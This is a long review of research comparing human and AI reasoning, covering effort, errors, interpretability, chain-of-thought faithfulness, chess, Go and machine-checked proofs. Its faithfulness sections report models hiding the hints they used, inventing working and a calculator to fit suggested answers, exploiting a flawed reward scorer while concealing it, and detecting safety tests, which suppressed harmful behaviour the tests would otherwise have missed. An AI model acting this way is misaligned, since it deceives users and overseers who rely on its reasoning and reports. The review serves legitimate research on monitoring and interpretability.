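People and reasoning models seem to find the same kinds of problem difficult. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave both groups seven kinds of problem. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. The problems that took the most time and tokens came from ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. An early version of the study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, had found the same pattern in four areas of reasoning.

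*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports how closely the time people spent on problems correlated with the number of tokens used by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, so one measure accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. Across kinds of problem it was 0.97. This is less impressive than it looks, because it compares only seven averages, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would put one-line sums at the easy end and ARC problems at the hard end.

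Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the tokens measure effort. They varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote on six of the tasks, and also removed the reasoning entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, though people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models merely reproduce a pattern in their training data, where harder problems come with longer solutions.

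Hu and Wang tested GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller relative on much the same tasks and reached a more favourable conclusion. Harder sums got longer chains of thought in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, which barely changed the length of the arithmetic answers, so the 48 results aren't independent. Having to carry a digit slows people down when a sum is in figures, but not reliably when it is in words. The larger model's token counts showed the same difference, which is harder to explain as a tendency to write more.

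They also cite earlier work on small models trained to imitate the long solutions of reasoning models. The small models' average correlation with the times people took was 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they imitated, which had been trained with rewards for correct answers. If the correlation came only from copying the length of solutions, the small models should have kept more of it.

A further objection is that a model could detect a problem's difficulty from its form, such as the number of premises, without doing more work. To address this, Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems that call for the best explanation of some facts, since their difficulty doesn't show in their form. Effort in people and models still matched, and both tended to make similar errors. The match became closer when the three models tested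 could explore several lines of reasoning.

None of this shows that people and models take the same steps. The psychologist Marin Dujmović points out that birds and cars both take longer to make longer journeys, which is no evidence that cars have wings. De Varda and colleagues have replied that they claim a similarity in how people and models match effort to problems, not in how they solve them. De Varda also notes that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and suspects that the real computation isn't in words. The similarity could come largely from the problems, if some take more work no matter who or what tries to solve them.

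### Reconstructing the rule behind a wrong answer

Wrong answers can say more about how someone reasoned than right ones, and ARC puzzles provide a great many. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, devised a way to recover the rule that might lie behind a particular wrong answer:

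1. They start with a short computer program that carries out the correct rule.
2. They show a language model the wrong answer and ask it to edit a few lines of the program so that it gives that answer.
3. They run each edited program and keep only those that do.

In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape out red and the rest blue. The most common human error matches the output of a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That program works for the first two examples but not for the third.

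The method found programs for about half of the errors that people made, apart from slips and blank answers, and for 51% to 63% of those made by two open reasoning models. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81% of the puzzles. GPT-OSS-120B solved 72% at its high effort setting, 51% at medium and 25% at low. People averaged 60% on a single attempt. The large effect of the effort setting on GPT-OSS-120B also bears on the objection from Vankov and colleagues, since most of their tasks may have been too easy for written reasoning to matter.

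People and models made similar mistakes, and both settled on rules that were too simple. The programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones, while control programs, which the researchers produced by applying the same method to correct answers, were 5% shorter. The programs for model errors were shorter than such controls by 12% for Qwen and 29% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Both people and models also accepted rules that fitted only some of the examples, and both failed most often by using the wrong feature of a shape, such as its being the rightmost one. LeGris and colleagues see this as a form of Simon's satisficing, since reasoners who can put in less effort seem to accept simpler rules.

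But how often people solved a puzzle was only weakly correlated with how often a model did (0.30 to 0.34), while the models' success rates were much more strongly correlated with one another (0.49 to 0.82). The errors also differed slightly. Models were two or three times as likely to use arithmetic that the puzzle didn't need, and people more often left out a drawing or colouring step.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to distinguish human errors from machine errors. The classifiers could identify the errors of GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, when it was less accurate than people, but couldn't reliably identify those of the two configurations that were more accurate than people. The stronger models' errors therefore seemed more human, at least when judged by rather crude features of the programs.

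The method is biased towards simple rules because its edits can shorten a program but never lengthen it. The comparison with correct answers accounts for some of this bias, but the method still can't explain most errors that make a rule more complicated. A language model also proposed the edits and sorted the errors into types. Several programs often fit the same error, so a program that gives the same wrong answer as a person may not be the rule that person used.

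### Common sense in 258 experiments

Most of these studies use a few tasks and a few models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, tested 50 models on 258 published experiments on common sense, with questions such as who is to blame for an accident, what somebody wants, or where a falling object will land. Most of these questions have no official right answer, so *COGGYM* measures how well a model's average answers predict people's average answers. The measure, *R*², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

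| Type of experiment | Best model | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better in all three. Among open models, size explained most of the trend, and once Wu and colleagues controlled for size, newer models matched people no better than older ones except on video. Models also improved much more slowly at matching people than they did on tests of mathematics, programming and science over the same two years. Wu and colleagues suggest that training works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for questions about blame. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model they examined most closely, matched people least well on physical reasoning in images and video.

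A replication of 15 of the experiments with 521 new people tested whether noisy human data explained Gemini's imperfect match with people. The new answers matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini on the same experiments. So the model was missing something that people do consistently.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the models' differences from people don't come from outperforming them. Only 11 of the experiments have accuracy scores. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini matched people more closely where it did better relative to them. This is good evidence about these tasks, but it doesn't conflict with Oh and Linzen's result. A model that is still catching up with people will become more like them as it improves. The reading studies suggest that the match starts to worsen only after a model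 overtakes people, and Gemini hadn't overtaken them on common sense.

That may also be the best explanation of the results on the bat problems. The models became more like people as they learned to understand the questions, then less so as they stopped making human errors. If so, whether a stronger model is more human-like depends on how its ability on the task compares with a person's. Effort may be an exception, because the same problems can require more effort from both people and a model, even when the model outperforms people.

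### What a fair test requires

Comparisons between people and models can mislead if the two don't take the same test. In a 2020 article, the psychologist Chaz Firestone asked researchers to distinguish a system's *performance* (what it does on a test) from its *competence* (what it is able to do). A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because something about the test prevented it from using that ability.

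Earlier work had found that people handled sentences nested inside one another better than language models did. But the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had only seen the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' input in 2022, the models did better than the people had.

Conditions can also favour the machine, since a model may have read the experiment and its results during training. Wu and colleagues checked for this by asking models to name the paper each experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments, but its recall of titles had no clear relation to how well it matched people's answers. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new problems to reduce the risk that models had already seen them, but putting new numbers in an old puzzle only partly solves this, as the trick of subtracting one shows.

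The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for another kind of unfairness, in which researchers hold animals or machines to a standard that people don't meet either. Someone makes this mistake if they dismiss a model because its account of its own reasoning is unreliable, while assuming that a person's would be reliable. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a machine's success because it used an unfamiliar method. A method can be general and dependable without being human. A model may still have reached the right answer by a trick, but a difference in method isn't enough to show that it did.

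A correlation between model and human results across problems, however high, usually fits several theories of how the model works. The most useful tests therefore change something and compare the result with what each theory predicts. For example, they remove the chain of thought, swap a believable conclusion for an unbelievable one, or hide the earlier part of a text.

### Whether the models reason

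Some researchers think no such test could show that language models reason, because of how they produce text. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes a model's output as a random walk through a network of words, in which the model picks each token by its probability. This procedure doesn't distinguish true continuations from false ones, so it produces correct and invented answers in the same way. A larger model predicts text more accurately, but its size doesn't give it a way to check the text against the world. People are slow and biased, but they keep correcting their beliefs through experience and contact with other people.

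One example is a transcript that contains the words "say that again and see what happens". Somebody in the room would hear the threat in the speaker's voice. A model has only the words and might take them as neutral. This is a disadvantage, but a person who had only the transcript would share it.

A problem with the argument is that its description also fits a person typing an essay. Each step of the walk depends on the entire text so far, and each word the person might type next also has some probability given everything she has written. The description doesn't explain how the probabilities are produced, and getting them right may sometimes require something very like reasoning. For example, being able to solve a new problem helps a great deal in predicting the last line of a correct solution. The argument also fits reasoning models less well than older ones, because developers reward reasoning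 models for answers that a computer has checked. That training treats right and wrong answers differently, at least in mathematics and programming.

Kempt and Lavie (2026) take the opposite view in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They accept that early language models were something like "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 term for systems that recombine words without understanding them. But they argue that a reasoning model does more than imitate a person thinking aloud, because it uses what it has written, tries other routes, finds some of its mistakes and solves problems that it couldn't otherwise solve. They support the last point with a mathematical result showing that networks of this type can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they answer at once. They think simulating reasoning is more like simulating addition,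 which produces an actual sum, than like simulating a storm, which produces no actual rain.

They accept that models lack common sense and experience of the world, which makes the models' reasoning brittle, and they don't claim that models reason as people do. They think the question should be whether a machine's reasoning is human-level, not whether it is human-like. Their argument is weakest in its reliance on the written steps. Where a model does as well without its chain of thought, as in most of Vankov and colleagues' tasks, the text may be little more than imitation. The ARC results are better evidence for their view, because GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly three times as many puzzles at high effort as at low.

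Both sides agree that the process isn't human, so part of their dispute is over what the word "reasoning" requires. Kempt and Lavie look at what the process achieves, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues require beliefs that respond to evidence. But the two sides should also expect different results when a model is given an unfamiliar problem. Suppose the same number of bats arrive every day, instead of the bats doubling. The cave is then half full after 30 days, but a model that has only learned how such puzzles usually end will say 59. One such failure would be weak evidence, since many people who knew the original puzzle would also say 59.

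## Studies of what happens inside the models

Behavioural tests rarely show how a model reached its answer, since different methods often produce the same answer. But researchers can record every number inside a language model, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer, which nobody can do with a person. Interpreting those numbers is harder than recording or changing them.

### Tracing a computation

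A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns that appear when the text involves something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

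1. They train a second network to imitate part of the model, using 30 million features in place of the model's own units.
2. For a particular prompt, they record which features are active and how strongly each one affects the others and the answer.
3. They drop the features with little influence, label the rest by looking at other texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. This gives a diagram of steps.
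4. They go back to the original model, suppress or add some features, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the imitation and only suggests how the original works. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and added ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model seems to take the two steps a person would take, although the diagram also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

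Although the model produces one word at a time, it can also plan ahead by choosing a later word first and writing towards it. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

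These tracings miss a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the diagrams cover a small fraction of what the model does, and the method doesn't explain why the model draws on one part of a prompt rather than another. The method found planned words in only about half of the poems, perhaps because the model doesn't always plan or because the method doesn't always detect planning. Lindsey and colleagues think a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large diagram, which would probably be as opaque to a reader as Humphreys's simulations.

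### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the tracing shows two parallel paths. One estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds the exact last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding the two, which leads to a total ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

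The last-digit path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also have. The same feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This result is stronger evidence that the feature helps with adding than a diagram would be.

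Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating positions on it, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward nine hours from six brings it to three. The hand then shows only the remainder, not the total, rather like Claude's last-digit path, so the two accounts may partly describe the same method.

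When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Some of this is close to the truth, because a feature for 6 + 9 did help to fix the last digit. But the tracing shows no carried 1 and no adding of the tens, and Claude's account leaves out the estimate of the total altogether. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths behind the 95 in this conversation, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. Its account is unfaithful because it includes steps that didn't produce the answer and omits steps that did. (The tracing could have missed a carrying step, but the paths it found seem sufficient without one.)

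This matters for predicting the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, never 105, but a system that misjudges the rough size of the total could get either.

The model's account resembles human confabulation in its source. The model draws on text in which people explain addition, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects seemed to draw on general beliefs about causes. But people who confabulate are sincere, and it is unclear whether a language model can be sincere or insincere about how it adds.

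### Whether a chain of thought names what drove the answer

Claude explained how it did the sum after giving the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and so could help produce it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this on early models by planting irrelevant cues in questions. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). Cues like this lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the cues. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as using their chains of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues. Shoppers did something similar when they praised the stockings on the right without mentioning position.

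*Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut short Claude models' chains of thought, added mistakes to them or reworded them. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, the missing half probably wasn't needed. Models can often reach the correct answer despite such changes, though how much they rely on the written reasoning depends on the model and the task.

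Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. Among the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, they counted how often its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

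| Model | Mentioned the hint, average of all kinds | Mentioned the "unauthorised access" hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 19% |

The models weren't just being brief, because chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar case inside the small Claude model, which they asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. When told that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (In radians, it is about 0.755.) When given a different answer, it wrote different working that led to that answer. Without a suggestion, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation. But when the problem required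 the square root of 0.64, the model did work out the root of 64, and wrong suggestions didn't change its final answer. The same model can therefore write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and an unfaithful one for another.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and argue for both answers. Something other than the arguments probably decided at least one of those answers. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models on this test, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* cites a similar result for three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, from a study that used only one kind of hint.

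*Lie to Me* also describes recent work that separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is roughly how well someone reading the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. Everything a model writes about its reasoning may be true and still leave out the one factor the reader needed to know. Monitorability varies sharply between model families. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models' chains of thought had become harder to monitor.

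Users often see only the final answer and its explanation, which may differ from the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in open-weight models, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the chain of thought may be more faithful than what users see.

Training can also teach a model not to mention something that influences its answers. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had penalised for mentioning those flaws. A feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. The model tended to add an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written. In one example, suppressing features of this kind cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The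 method successfully traced this behaviour, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that it could easily miss something equally important in another model.

### What the model is ready to say

The same research group has since looked for internal states that a model could put into words even when it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the following for each layer ℓ:

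*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>]

Here *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the model's state at layer ℓ for the token at position *t*, stored as a list of numbers. The fraction measures how a small change to that state would alter the final layer at the same position or a later one (*t*′). The final layer determines the model's output. E is the average over all such positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging finds the states that tend to lead to a particular word in general, rather than because of something peculiar to one text. Applied to a new state, *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score, and researchers read the highest-scoring words.

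Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, their method found the words "halfway" and "done" inside the model, though neither word was in the request or the answer. In other cases, they found signs that the model had detected a bug in some code or a trick hidden in search results.

Gurnee and colleagues call the states that this method identifies the J-space, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. On that theory, many specialised processes run without a person's awareness, and a small shared workspace holds what the person can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe an image that pops into her head but has no access to the processes that adjust her posture. Most of the model's features lay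 outside the J-space, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and could parse what it read, but struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down.

If this is right, a model could report some of its reasoning accurately but not most of its computation. One experiment suggests that the reportable part affects what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks also improved, although they hadn't trained it on those. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space during these tasks, and removing them undid most of the improvement. What the model would have said about its principles was therefore related to how it acted, unlike its account of carrying the one.

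But a model can also have such states without mentioning them in its output. In some safety tests, words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, which suggests that the model had detected that it was being tested. Removing these states sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the test would otherwise have missed.

The method is approximate. It handles concepts that correspond to a single token but misses many that need several, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also produces only a list of words, which doesn't show how the model is using an idea such as "leverage", even when that word is at the top. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but their commentary is not a fully independent check. They wrote it after several exchanges with one of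 the researchers, while the report was still changing partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Searching a model for words can't reveal a concept that people have no word for. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from its network. This supports the view that different learners develop similar concepts if they face the same problem.

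The overlap between human and machine concepts may have limits. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. The deeper layers may encode concepts that people lack, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

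Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and to teach them to people. They represent a concept as a vector *v*, which is a direction in the network's internal states. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so every position offers a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. They look for the simplest vector that distinguishes them:

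minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t* ≤ *T*

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's state *t* steps into the preferred line, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> is its state at the same point in a rejected line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, removes whatever isn't needed. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

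This produces many vectors that are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct a vector more accurately from the network's states in AlphaZero's games than from its states in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

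Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change in percentage points |
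|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the concepts and 47% after. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. Without that pawn advance, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four, but called one of the ideas "not natural". Schut and colleagues struggle to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

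Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues present the result only as a proof of concept. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. If studying had no effect, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would still improve about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since the usual calculation across the 13 concepts would give at least 0.3 with these counts. The researchers allocated the puzzles at random, but the later ones may still have been easier by chance. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

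The study is still some evidence against Schwartz's view that people will understand machines no better than cats understand calculus, because people seem to have learned something from a machine that plays far better than they do. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters selected concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, and the pupils were among the best chess players in the world.

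### Whether an explanation has to match the computation

One could reply that a useful explanation doesn't need to match the computation. Carrying the one still justifies the answer 95, and the grandmasters learned from examples of good play without knowing how AlphaZero's network works.

Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a related argument in the 2025 post *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. A hint that gives away the answer requires no working, so a model can use it without mentioning it. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, those steps have to contain much of the reasoning, and a reader has a better chance of seeing what the model is doing. This would make chains of thought more informative on hard problems, such as the ARC puzzles, than on most of the problems Vankov and colleagues used.

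The reply works when someone wants to know whether an answer is right and can check the explanation. It fails in the cosine example if the reader can't check the cosine, because the model chose its working to fit the suggested answer. The working then adds no evidence for that answer, though it may well make the reader more confident in it. The reply also fails when someone wants to know what caused a decision. The loan applicant who suspects her postcode affected the decision would learn more if somebody changed only the postcode and checked whether the decision changed.

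## What happened when machines surpassed people in Go and mathematics

In Go and mathematics, people can check whether a machine is right without relying on its explanation. Counting the points settles who has won a game of Go, and a proof assistant can check a proof step by step. An explanation that doesn't match the machine's computation therefore does less harm in these fields than in ones without such checks. In both fields, people have learned that a machine outdid them before they understood how, and have then tried to understand it.

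### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled the professional commentators. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, where players had long thought such a move gave away too much territory. The program had learned partly from records of human games, and one of its networks estimated how likely a person was to choose each move. It put the chance of a person choosing this one at about 1 in 10,000, but AlphaGo's search favoured it anyway. So the program could predict human play fairly well, but departed from it when its calculations favoured a different move.

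In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, including Griffiths, studied how professional Go players' moves changed after programs surpassed them. For each of more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. This required simulating 58 billion patterns of play, or about 10,000 per move. Professionals made significantly better moves once superhuman programs existed. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better play.

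The measure counts a move as good if a strong program rates it highly, so part of the improvement may come from professionals memorising openings that similar programs recommend. They can play a good move from memory without understanding why it is good. Other changes in professional Go after 2016 may also have contributed. Still, human play seems to have become more like machine play.

### A proof that nobody had surveyed

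Mathematicians had to decide how to judge a computer's work much earlier. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that, whichever arrangement the map contained, there would be a smaller map that also needed five colours. That is impossible if the first map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

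In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether an argument that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof. Believing the theorem meant trusting that a computer had worked properly, which is more like trusting an experiment than following a proof. Haken seems to have been untroubled. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) recounts that Haken told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could have printed the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, and asked who would have wanted to see it.

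Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, thinks the four-colour proof left human understanding mostly intact, because people devised the strategy and the computer's share was tedious but not deep. He says much the same of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Hales's team finished checking that proof with proof assistants in 2014. For Gamburd, the turning point comes when nobody understands why a theorem is true, regardless of how much of the work a machine did. His view of the four-colour proof may be a little generous, since someone who knows the strategy still can't say why all those arrangements work, although she does know what the computer was checking and why it mattered.

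### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Proof assistants address much of Tymoczko's worry. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Mathematicians later adopted it. They write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's language, and a small part of the software called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. For instance, the kernel can verify that 2 + 2 = 4 by unfolding the definitions of 2, 4 and addition until both sides are the same expression. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it.

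The kernel is a program too, so it could have bugs. But people have written versions of it in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. A proof that passes several versions is about as well checked as any argument has ever been.

But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as typed. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13. She should write that for every number *n* there is such a pair larger than *n*. If she leaves out "larger than *n*", the pair 3 and 5 proves her statement for every *n*. Lean will accept the proof, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes. In the comments on the blog post, one reader considers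 this kind of error more likely than a bug in Lean, and another warns that someone who doesn't know Lean doesn't know what they have formalised.

The danger has probably grown as the work has become easier. Early projects in Lean needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. By September 2026, people could leave the writing to AI, and Anthropic had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a few experts can read it even if nobody can read the rest.

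### A verified theorem and an unread paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. According to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that a flow can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid, a result that covers two of the four statements in the Clay Institute's formulation.

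NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens. At the speaking rate Griffiths used in the estimate for GPT-3, a person would need about 1,600 years to say that much. OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript and, according to Gamburd, 616,000 lines of Lean.

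Most mathematicians accepted the theorem because the Lean code passed, but they complained that it had taught them very little. James Maynard of Oxford, a winner of the Fields Medal, told NPR that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into another. Readers need these explanations to learn from a long proof, even when it is correct. Gómez-Serrano thought the paper could help the field after some serious rewriting.

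The use of AI doesn't seem to explain why the manuscript was so hard to learn from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using language models on the same problem, building on pencil-and-paper work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Gamburd notes that in a half-hour telephone call, Buckmaster explained to Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, the main ideas of their result on a related problem. Buckmaster admits that his own paper was rushed and isn't well written either, though he says its introduction has all the key ideas. A person who had followed the work as it developed could at least identify those ideas.

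### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the 166 pages are correct. The usual test of whether an AI system has translated a written proof into Lean is whether Lean accepts the code, and the system can pass that test by proving the theorem in a different way.

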